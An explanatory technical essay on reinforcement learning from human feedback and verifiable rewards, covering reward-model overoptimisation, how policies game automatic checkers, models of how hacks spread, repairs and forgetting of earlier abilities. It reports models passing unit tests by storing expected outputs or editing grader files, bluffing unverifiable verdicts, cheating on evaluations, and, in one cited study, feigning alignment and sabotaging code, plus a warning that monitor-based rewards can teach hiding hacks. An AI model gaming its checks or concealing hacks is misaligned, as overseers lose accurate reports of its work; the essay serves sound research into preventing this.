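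The true reward falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the starting model. The proxy learns from the starting model's responses. If longer answers were usually better among those, the proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it in answers far longer than any in its training data. Gao and colleagues think this out-of-range failure causes most of the decline in their experiments, and they link it to $\beta$. They link noise selection to $\alpha$ being smaller than the slope of the proxy score. They didn't separate the two causes experimentally.

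*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the second problem as a distribution mismatch. The reward model is usually fitted to be accurate on average over the starting model's responses, but the policy's responses change after the first update. Even unlimited data from the starting model might not lead to the best policy. The paper proposes retraining the reward model in stages on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those whose responses the current policy would be likely to write. This reached a higher final reward with no new labels, whereas standard PPO stagnated. Reweighting is limited because it adds no information about responses that the starting model never produced.

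### How much drift the data can support

If the proxy is only reliable near its training data, the distance that a policy can safely travel should depend on how much data there is. Gao and colleagues varied the amount but found no tidy law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one: the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)},$$

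where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the allowed KL(policy ‖ reference).

The argument assumes that the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ draws is, on average, about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, and always picking it produces a KL divergence of about $\log N$ nats. A KL budget of $K$ nats therefore allows a gain of at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and in this model they carry no information about any others. The gain therefore can't exceed about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$, the expected advantage of the best of those responses, however large the KL budget is. The useful KL budget thus grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so collecting ten times as many raises it by about 2.3 nats.

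Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so this result shows strongly diminishing returns but does not clearly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. With noise-free labels, the advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the larger proxies. With noisy labels, about a third of which were wrong, the fits were slightly looser.

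These tests used best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates and a second method that reweights existing samples, neither of which trains a policy. In the 2022 experiments, PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL budget from one method shouldn't be applied to the other. The theory also bounds the best gain achievable from the data, and that gain levels off. Whether quality then falls depends on how wrong the proxy is about responses outside its data.

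### What policies learn to exploit

Quality can level off rather than fall as the proxy score rises. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) repeated the proxy-and-gold experiment with small Qwen and Llama policies, using the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score. They trained for 600 steps with a KL penalty and a constant learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. In one run, the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations from its peak in any run. The KL penalty may have prevented a larger drop, but the evidence for that comes from single runs at other penalty strengths.

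Two proxy reward models with the same accuracy can lead to very different behaviour. A Qwen-based and a Llama-based proxy each agreed with the gold labels on 79.8% of held-out pairs. Wang, Du and colleagues asked the trained policies about studies, laws, towns and companies that do not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details 97% to 100% of the time, up from 83% and 95% before training. Those trained against the Llama proxy did so only 17% to 30% of the time, but they also stopped answering 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Neither proxy checked facts, and the Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident specifics while the Llama proxy favoured signs of diligence.

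Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, barely changed. Sycophantic responses had much lower gold scores than honest ones but about the same proxy scores, so training did not push the model toward or away from them. Bad behaviour gets worse when the proxy rewards it, but tends to stay at its old level when the proxy merely fails to penalise it.

A formula makes this precise. Let $f$ be some feature of a response, such as its number of headings. Over a short stretch of training, the average of $f$ changes by approximately

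$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f] \approx \kappa\,\text{Cov}(f, r),$$

where the covariance is taken over responses to the same prompt and $\kappa$ grows with the learning rate and the number of steps. If half the responses to a prompt contain a list, and those score 0.4 higher on average, the covariance is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.1$ and lists become more common. If the two halves score the same, the covariance is zero. The learning rate appears only in $\kappa$, so lowering it slows the spread of lists but doesn't reverse it.

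Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the formula in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They altered a reward model to raise or lower its scores for headings, lists and other features, then used each feature's covariance with the change in score to forecast the effect of training on each altered model. They fixed the forecasts before starting 54 training runs. The forecasts got the direction right in all 20 cases where their sign was consistent, and they explained 82% of the change in headings, lists and length after 200 steps. These figures exclude two of the eight altered models, under a rule set in advance, because response length ran out of control. The policy had only 1.7 billion parameters, but the forecast takes little compute, since it requires only sampling about 16 responses per prompt and scoring them with both reward models.

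### Correcting the reward during a run

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, observed an actual decline on outside benchmarks in a much larger model, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. They trained it for 200 steps at a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$, once on replies for clinical counselling and once on short stories. In both tasks, the benchmark score first improved and then fell, while the reward-model score kept rising. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The patterns also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. The share of reasoning traces that named the online forum behind the story prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

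Their remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties to the reward as new patterns emerge:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, with their scores and a label showing whether training is reinforcing each one.
2. It looks for a repeated pattern that the reward model seems to favour and writes at most one new penalty, with a description of the pattern.
3. A smaller model checks every training response against all current penalties, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward.
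4. A penalty lapses once none of the sampled responses trigger it.

The benchmark for counselling is MindEval and the one for stories is EQ-Bench Creative Writing.

| | Reward model only | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| MindEval, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| MindEval, step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| EQ-Bench, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| EQ-Bench, step 200 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

The penalised runs had lower reward-model scores near the end (0.92 against 1.00 for counselling, and 10.93 against 12.19 for stories) but better benchmark results. Their benchmark results also peaked higher, which suggests that the penalties do more than postpone the decline. Both penalised runs still ended below their best checkpoint, so some overoptimisation probably remained. The benchmarks only estimate quality, and outsiders can't repeat the counselling experiment because its data and reward model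 are private. The method also works only after a pattern has become visible, so "Okay" spread just as fast with Dynalize as without it until a penalty covered it.

Occasional checks can help when a more reliable "gold" score exists but is too expensive to use on every response. Wang, Du and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the gold score on a random fraction of training responses and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the response by too much. They kept the expected penalty constant, so rarer checks carried larger penalties. Checking 20% of responses instead of 2% raised the policy's win rate by about 4 percentage points in comparisons by independent judge models. Rare checks with large penalties barely beat no checks. When they instead checked every response that met a fixed rule, they found a small excess of responses just below the rule's threshold, an early sign that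 the policy was learning to stay under it.

### Retraining the reward model

The older remedy is to stop, collect preferences on the policy's new responses, train a new reward model and continue. The formula for $R(d)$ gives a rough idea of the benefit. Gao and colleagues split a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds of $d/k$ and assumed that each new proxy is as good around the current policy as the first was around the starting one. Adding up the rounds gives

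$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k.$$

In the invented example, a single round to $d = 12.18$ produces no gain, while four rounds covering the same total distance produce a gain of 6.75, almost four times the best result from a single round. The extra term comes entirely from $\beta$. In this calculation, refreshing the proxy repairs out-of-range errors, but selecting for noise reduces the gain as much as before. The formula also predicts that the gain grows without limit as $k$ increases, so it must fail for very short rounds.

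Actually running repeated rounds brings smaller benefits. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million, and a gold reward model of 7 billion. Each round collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once KL from the starting policy passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and a small gap remained after the fourth under every variant.

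Proxy reward models trained on preference data pooled from all rounds did better than those trained only on the latest data or on a fixed-size sample. When the proxies were small, averaging the scores of successive reward models was no better than using the newest one alone, but combining them was more useful at the larger size.

The choice of starting point for each round mattered even more. The most reliable approach was to restart from the original supervised model with the better proxy. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to low entropy, meaning that after so much optimisation the policy's responses varied too little for training to find better ones. Starting from a blend of old and new weights allowed a partial recovery, except in the worst-affected runs. These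 results cast some doubt on the calculation above, which assumes that each round builds on the last. They are not conclusive, because these rounds ran well past the point where quality peaked, and shorter rounds might have left the policy in a better state.

How the new reward model differs from the old one also matters. Partway through training, Wang, Zhang and colleagues replaced a proxy trained on 3,000 comparisons with one trained on 20,000 or 80,000. The gold score rose and the gap shrank within 30 steps under all three replacements they tried, and the replacements ranked in the same order at step 200. Responses still kept getting longer and more heavily formatted.

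Fixing only the known flaws worked less well. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to the roughly 30,000 comparisons used to train their counselling reward model. The new pairs contrasted good responses with ones showing the patterns Dynalize had found. Accuracy on held-out comparisons hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy on the new reward model alone, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the policy exploited mostly different patterns.

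Reward hacking can go undetected in short trial runs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues altered reward models feature by feature, and the models' ranking by the gap between proxy and gold scores nearly reversed between about step 25 and step 200. The policy drifted furthest where the alteration had lowered the reward for headings, and most of the late growth in the gap came from behaviour outside the five features they measured.

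## Reward hacking against automatic checkers

A program that grades answers applies the same rule no matter how far the policy drifts, so it avoids the errors a learned reward model makes on responses unlike its training data. But the rule covers only what its programmers thought to check, and training reinforces any response that satisfies it.

### How wrong responses pass

A program can pass its unit tests without being correct, for example by storing the expected outputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes two defects in such checkers. Some run only the visible tests, and others accept printed text as evidence that the code works. The problem is worse when the policy can edit the files that grade it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) builds a test environment for this case, in which the model receives an arithmetic puzzle with a solution file and a test file. A response counts as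 a hack if the tests pass although the solution is wrong.

Mathematics offers fewer ways to hack the reward, because matching the final answer is close to the real goal. A checker will still accept a correct answer that rests on invalid reasoning. A poorly written *answer extractor*, the code that finds the final answer in the text, may also give credit for a response that lists several guesses.

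Developers often add small reward terms for format or length, and GRPO can give these far more influence than their size suggests. On prompts that are too hard for the policy, these terms determine the whole update. Suppose that none of 8 responses solves the problem and 2 of them earn a format bonus of 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels the 0.1, so those two get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they had been the only correct answers.

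Exploitable checkers are common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work through a computer terminal. The auditors prompted three leading models to cheat, without showing them the checkers' code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0. A model that isn't told to cheat may find far fewer exploits during ordinary training.

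### How fast a rare hack spreads

Imagine a policy with only two behaviours: an honest attempt, which earns an average reward of $r_G$, and a hack, which earns $r_H$. Let $h$ be the probability of the hack. The simplest case to analyse is *natural policy gradient*, a variant of the policy gradient that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its weights. As *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows, each update then multiplies the probability of an action by $\exp(\eta A)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is the action's average reward minus the policy's average reward. Taking the ratio of the two probabilities cancels both the rescaling and the policy's average:

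$$\log\frac{h_{t+1}}{1-h_{t+1}} = \log\frac{h_t}{1-h_t} + \eta\,(r_H - r_G).$$

At each step, the log-odds of the hack rise by the learning rate times the hack's reward advantage. The log-odds are about −6.9 at a probability of 0.1% and zero at 50%, so if each step adds 0.05, the hack takes about 138 steps to go from 0.1% to 50%. At half the learning rate, it takes about 276.

| Step | Hack share, +0.05 per step | Hack share, +0.025 per step |
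|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 46 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 92 | 9% | 1% |
| 138 | 50% | 3% |
| 184 | 91% | 9% |
| 276 | 99.9% | 50% |

Growth is steady in log-odds but looks sudden in percentages, so a trial run that stops at step 46 would give little warning. Both columns pass through the same values at different times. As long as the hack receives more reward than honest work, a lower learning rate only delays its takeover, unless the schedule limits how far the policy moves in total, as one that decays to zero may do. Reversing the growth requires changing the rewards, for example with a repair that makes $r_H$ smaller than $r_G$.

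### What this model leaves out

Ordinary policy gradients amplify rare behaviour more slowly. According to *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), the gradient for each action includes the action's probability as a factor, so a response that the policy almost never gives is barely reinforced. If a hack always passes and an honest attempt always fails, the ordinary gradient needs about 20,000 steps to raise the hack from 0.1% to 50%, with a learning rate of 0.05 and a single log-odds parameter. GRPO falls in between, because dividing by the standard deviation makes updates larger when successes are rare. The GRPO equation derived in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives about 1,260 steps. Learning rates aren't directly comparable across these methods, so the counts are only illustrative, but halving the rate doubles the number of steps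 in all of them.

The equations also describe averages, whereas real training samples a limited number of responses. With 256 responses per update, a hack with a probability of 0.1% appears about once every four updates, and one with a probability of exactly zero never appears. Training can't reinforce a hack until it has appeared in a sampled response.

The largest simplification is treating the hack's reward advantage as fixed. If the policy gets better at honest work, that advantage shrinks and may change sign. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied this with rewards for verdicts that no test can confirm. In one task, a model judges whether a Python function contains a bug. It can answer "buggy" and give an input that makes the function fail, which a program can verify. It can also answer "correct", which receives a reward $b$ without any check. If a valid counterexample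 receives a reward $r$ and the model's attempts to find one succeed with probability $p$, bluffing with "correct" has the higher expected reward whenever $b > pr$.

Tests of this threshold covered seven settings, including logic puzzles, code and grade-school mathematics. No run that started with $pr/b$ above 1 ended with the model bluffing almost everywhere. Just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model's skill improved in time. On one logic task at $pr/b = 0.95$, honesty fell in all four runs with a working checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In four comparison runs, the honest verdict was rewarded at random, with the same average reward at the start, and honesty collapsed in all four. A lower learning rate would presumably slow both the spread of bluffing and the improvement in skill, so it is not an obvious remedy.

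### Predicting the onset of hacking

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded how hacking spread in 325 GRPO runs. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard programming problems with deliberate loopholes. The policy could pass one set of problems by supplying its own weak tests and the other by memorising the examples in the prompt. They define the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack.

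Policies that hacked more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. The two-behaviour model allows for this, because the time to onset depends only on the logarithm of the starting rate but is inversely proportional to the reward advantage. A hack that starts at 0.1% takes 138 steps to reach 50%, while one that starts at 1% with half the reward advantage takes 184. Deng and colleagues also found large differences between training recipes with the same starting policy, and between repeated runs of the same recipe.

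Sampling more responses per prompt could make reward hacking start earlier, probably because a rare hack turns up sooner. Putting easy problems first could have the same effect. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for the end of training, when correct answers are too rare to compete with a hack the policy has already found.

A lower learning rate may also have kept hacking from taking over in some of Deng and colleagues' runs. Most of their recipes used a peak rate of $7\times10^{-5}$ and a cosine decay. For the one test recipe at $3\times10^{-5}$, the error in predicting the median onset was exactly zero, both for their simulator and for estimates from repeated real runs. They record the final step as the onset for any run in which hacking never takes over, so the typical run at the lower rate most likely ended before that happened, which would mean that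 the decay capped its total movement.

The simulator extends the two-behaviour model. For every training prompt it tracks the log-odds of correct, hacked and other responses, and it learns from real runs how reinforcing a behaviour on one prompt changes behaviour on the others. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, Deng and colleagues predicted the median onset of hacking for eight recipes on the larger one. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates based on five real runs of each recipe. Without the low-rate recipe, the errors were 12.9% and 26.9%. They then used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the training problems. In real runs with these orderings, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings. All the problems came from one pool, so it is unclear how well a fitted simulator would work in a different environment.

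### When a hack pays the same as a correct answer

Many hacks earn exactly the same reward as a correct answer. In the two-behaviour model, training never changes the odds between two responses with equal reward, so training against a flawed checker would preserve the starting ratio of correct answers to these hacks. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) proves this for any update that multiplies probabilities by a function of the reward. It also cites a preregistered comparison of leaky and hardened test suites (Zhang, 2026), which suggested that the wrong programs a trained model writes are ones its base model already wrote.

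In a related analysis, Rad and colleagues argue that checker errors hardly matter as long as the checker is better than chance. They measure a checker by $J$, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their analysis, GRPO eliminates wrong answers when $J$ is positive, with noise only slowing the process, but wrong answers take over when $J$ is negative. The outcome also changed at $J = 0$ when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with artificial checker errors.

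The argument assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of passing. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, so that $J$ is 0.90. If that 5% consists of a single trick that always passes, the trick has a higher pass rate than correct answers, and training will make it more common relative to them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested systematic errors of this kind on a simple task. Training slowed, levelled off or collapsed depending on the pattern of errors, and neither the overall error rate nor $J$ predicted the outcome well.

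Even when a hack and a correct answer have equal pass rates, ordinary gradients can shift the balance between them. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive how. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of those that are hacks. Let $\bar s_H$, $\bar s_G$ and $\bar s_N$ be the directions in weight space that make hacks, correct answers and rejected answers more likely. Then the log-odds of a hack against a correct answer change at the rate

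$$p(1-p)\Big[(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N) + q\,\|\bar s_H-\bar s_G\|^2\Big].$$

The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so hacks that are already common tend to become more common. The first term can have either sign, and it is positive when learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers.

Moya and colleagues tested reward hacking in Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker verified only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the rest wrong, so copying it produced a hack, meaning a wrong answer that the checker accepted. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted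 99.4% of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The large initial share of hacks matters, since in a simpler simulated task, correctness fell throughout training when hacks started as half of the accepted answers but kept improving when they started as a tenth.

### One error on many prompts

Because a policy uses the same weights for every prompt, what it learns on one prompt can amplify or suppress a hack on others. If the checker accepts a wrong answer on one prompt, updates on that prompt make the answer more likely, while updates on prompts where the checker rejects it make it less likely.

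Li and colleagues isolated this effect by training a transformer of about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer on every problem, so its error rate stayed constant. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the answers that the checker accepted were wrong. After it, this proportion fell to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 had the same one, it averaged 16%, though individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the outcome no longer depended on how many problems shared a wrong answer.

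Roughly, an error shared across prompts becomes more common when the checker accepts it at a higher rate than it accepts the policy's answers overall. That overall pass rate rises during training, so an error can spread early and recede later.

Raising the learning rate increased hacking in these experiments. When all problems shared one wrong answer, tripling the rate from 0.001 to 0.003 raised the average increase in hacking from 3 to 60 percentage points, although the final reward was almost the same. At 0.01, hacking grew even when every problem had its own wrong answer, and true accuracy in that setting fell to 27.5%. A reward that can't distinguish a hack from a correct answer doesn't determine which one the policy settles on, and the learning rate can affect the outcome. This is an exception to the rule that learning rates only change the timing. Whether it matters in large models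 is unknown, since Li and colleagues planted the errors through supervised training and each one was a single two-digit string.

### A small length term and a late collapse

Length terms can damage a policy without any flaw in the way the checker judges answers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason more briefly. Correct answers earned 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. Some runs also applied a length term to wrong answers, with a weight as low as 0.01. These are the accuracy and average response length on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

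| Step | No length term on wrong answers, first run | No length term on wrong answers, second run | Weight of 0.01 on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8%, 5,553 tokens | 88.8%, 5,553 tokens | 88.8%, 5,553 tokens |
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 |

With a length term weighted at 0.01, accuracy held up for 400 steps while responses shrank by almost half, and then accuracy fell. It also eventually fell with weights of 0.05 and 0.10. All eight reward designs that applied a continuous length term to wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six designs that didn't apply one to wrong answers.

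Lee and colleagues blame group normalisation. If all 16 responses to a prompt are wrong, their rewards differ only by the length penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation makes even a tiny penalty produce full-sized advantages. They also claim that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths become similar. That can't be right, because a standardised score in a group of 16 never exceeds $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. But the amplification within that limit is enough to explain why a weight of 0.01 is not negligible.

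A more serious problem is that the printed reward formula for the 0.01 run penalises *short* wrong answers, while the paper's analysis assumes a penalty on long ones. If the code followed the printed formula, the penalty would have encouraged longer wrong answers, not shorter ones. A separate run with a uniform length penalty, whose formula is unambiguous, also collapsed, to 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens. But one of the two runs with no length term on wrong answers collapsed too, which suggests that the brevity bonus for correct answers can cause a collapse by itself.

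The policy lost reward as well as accuracy, so this was not reward hacking in the usual sense. Putting the MATH-500 figures into the formula for correct answers gives an average reward of roughly 0.97 at the start of the 0.01 run and 0.83 at the end. Comparisons within each group favoured shorter responses even though the policy as a whole was getting worse. There was some warning in the collapsing runs, where more than half of the groups had no variation in reward about 200 steps before accuracy dropped.

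One remedy is to give a brevity bonus only to correct answers, measure it against the current typical length, and reduce it when accuracy falls. After 1,200 steps, the model scored 88.4% with 2,134 tokens per response.

### Effects beyond the training task

A model that learns to hack in one environment may also misbehave in others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic taught a model about hacking strategies and then trained it on coding environments from the company's real training runs. The model learnt to hack, and in other settings it began to feign agreement with its training goals, cooperate with malicious users and try to sabotage code. Further safety training on chat-style prompts improved its behaviour in chat but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. Telling the model during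 training that hacking was acceptable prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though it still learnt to hack. Because the experimenters supplied the knowledge of hacking, the study is better evidence of what can follow from hacking than of how often this happens.

Hacking also makes a model's abilities harder to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half its attempts. On METR's standard agent setup, the model had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). Counting the same attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them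 gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (R&D World). METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The results show that a score from an automatic checker can be off by a factor of more than 20 even in a finished model, though they don't show whether the model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning.

### Repairing the checker

Repairing a checker so that it no longer rewards a hack can reverse the hack's growth, and this takes the least work before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* proposes fuzzing the checker, or feeding it many deliberately wrong responses to find any that pass. One round is unlikely to be enough. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* argues for a new search after every repair, since fixing one weakness leaves the others in place.

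The number of errors that a repair removes from a checker is a poor measure of how well the repair works. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that eliminated the same number of wrongly accepted answers. One made the checker reject a single wrong answer that it had accepted on every problem, and the other made it reject a different wrong answer on each problem. After training at a learning rate of 0.001, true accuracy was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At 0.003, the gap widened to 38 percentage points. The checker's own reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so the training curves would not have shown the difference in accuracy.

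Moya and colleagues prove a general version of that last point. A training log contains prompts, responses, the checker's verdicts and quantities computed from them. The log would look the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were hacks, so no method that uses the log alone can reliably tell the two cases apart. The proof doesn't rule out a monitor that recognises hard-coded answers, because it uses outside knowledge of what a correct answer looks like. But Deng and colleagues warn that including a monitor's verdict in the reward can teach the policy to hide its hacks.

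In the digit-replacement task, Moya and colleagues used audits to reveal whether some accepted responses were actually correct. At each update, they computed the change in weights that would make the audited hacks less likely, removed the part that would alter the overall acceptance rate, and applied the rest. Auditing every accepted response raised correctness on test prompts from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of those responses raised it to 95.2%. The audits made no mistakes, which is easy to ensure for digit strings but much harder for long programs.

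Another option is to increase the reward for answers that the checker can verify, but the reward can be set too high. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised $pr/b$ to 3, their two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, because the reward for reporting a bug was so large. A temporary increase worked better. On the harder logic task, they first rewarded the model only for verified answers, then cut that reward to a level at which $pr/b$ for the original model was 0.92. The model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. When they trained it at that lower reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and had recovered to at most 47% after 160 steps.

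## Forgetting of earlier abilities

Even a perfect reward covers only the tasks in the training set. If that set contains no translation tasks, an update that makes the model worse at translating does not lower its reward.

Early preference-trained models had this problem and scored worse on some standard tests after training. The loss became known as an "alignment tax" (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026, *Retaining by Doing*). The developers of OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, mixed the PPO updates with ordinary pretraining updates, which train the model to predict general text, to limit drift more than a KL penalty alone would (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Reasoning Gains*).

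### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied how much forgetting depends on the training method. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, on picking up a can in simulation. For each task, they trained one group of models by reinforcement learning, with a 0-or-1 reward and no KL penalty, and another by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT data were correct solutions written by other models. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

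A fair comparison of forgetting has to account for how much each model learned, since a model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the *Pareto frontiers* of reinforcement learning and SFT. Each frontier consists of the models whose accuracy on the new task can't be improved without a greater loss on the old ones. Under reinforcement learning, old scores hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Under SFT they fell, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, started from higher scores but showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT.

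Small learning rates don't explain the difference in forgetting between reinforcement learning and SFT. The reinforcement learning runs on language models used constant rates of $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ after a short warmup, at least ten times the rate in the *DeepSeekMath* run. SFT used an overlapping range. But the runs made only one pass through their data, so they don't show what happens over thousands of updates.

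Benchmark scores can also fall because a model's answer format has changed, even if the underlying ability is intact. To check for this, Shenfeld and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with those of the starting model. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, at about the same new-task accuracy. SFT had therefore changed more than the answer format. Some of the lost abilities may still be recoverable, since Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a little retraining can restore them.

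### Drift on the new task as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy version of the problem because they needed far more runs to look for the cause of forgetting than is practical with language models. They trained a small network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different policies could reach full accuracy. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

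The best predictor of forgetting was KL(start ‖ tuned), averaged over inputs from the *new* task. A single quadratic function of this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods, and such a curve explained 71% in the language models. If the relationship holds generally, developers can estimate forgetting without data from the old tasks.

KL(start ‖ tuned) rises sharply when the tuned model abandons earlier behaviour, which makes it a natural measure of forgetting. Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation with the opposite direction, KL(tuned ‖ start). In the toy task the direction made little difference, since KL(tuned ‖ start) still explained 93% of the variation in forgetting. This weakens the paper's claim that no alternative came close, and suggests that the KL figure most training software already logs could serve as a warning. Changes in the weights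 predicted forgetting much less well, explaining between 34% and 58% of the variation depending on the measure.

### The closest correct policy

If KL from the start determines forgetting, the best policy is the one that solves the new task while staying closest to the starting model. Suppose that, for an image of an even digit, the starting network gives label 4 a probability of 40%, label 0 a probability of 10%, and odd labels the remaining 50%. Here are three policies that solve the task:

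| Tuned policy | KL(tuned ‖ start) | KL(start ‖ tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0 | 2.30 | 3.20 |
| Answers 0 and 4 equally often | 0.92 | 1.71 |
| Answers 4 four times as often as 0 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

(To keep KL(start ‖ tuned) finite, the last column leaves 1% on the odd labels and, in the first row, 1% on label 4.)

The third policy keeps the starting ratio between the correct answers, and no correct policy is closer. To see why, let $p$ be the starting distribution, $S$ the set of correct answers, and $q$ any distribution that gives only correct answers. Then

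$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the minimum is at $q = p(\cdot \mid S)$, the starting distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled.

Shenfeld and colleagues computed this distribution for every image and sampled SFT labels from it. This *oracle* SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning and achieved the best trade-off of any method they tried. SFT with arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit, did worse than both. Although they tested the oracle only on the toy task, the result suggests that forgetting depends on which of the many correct distributions the training data represent, and is not inherent to supervised training.

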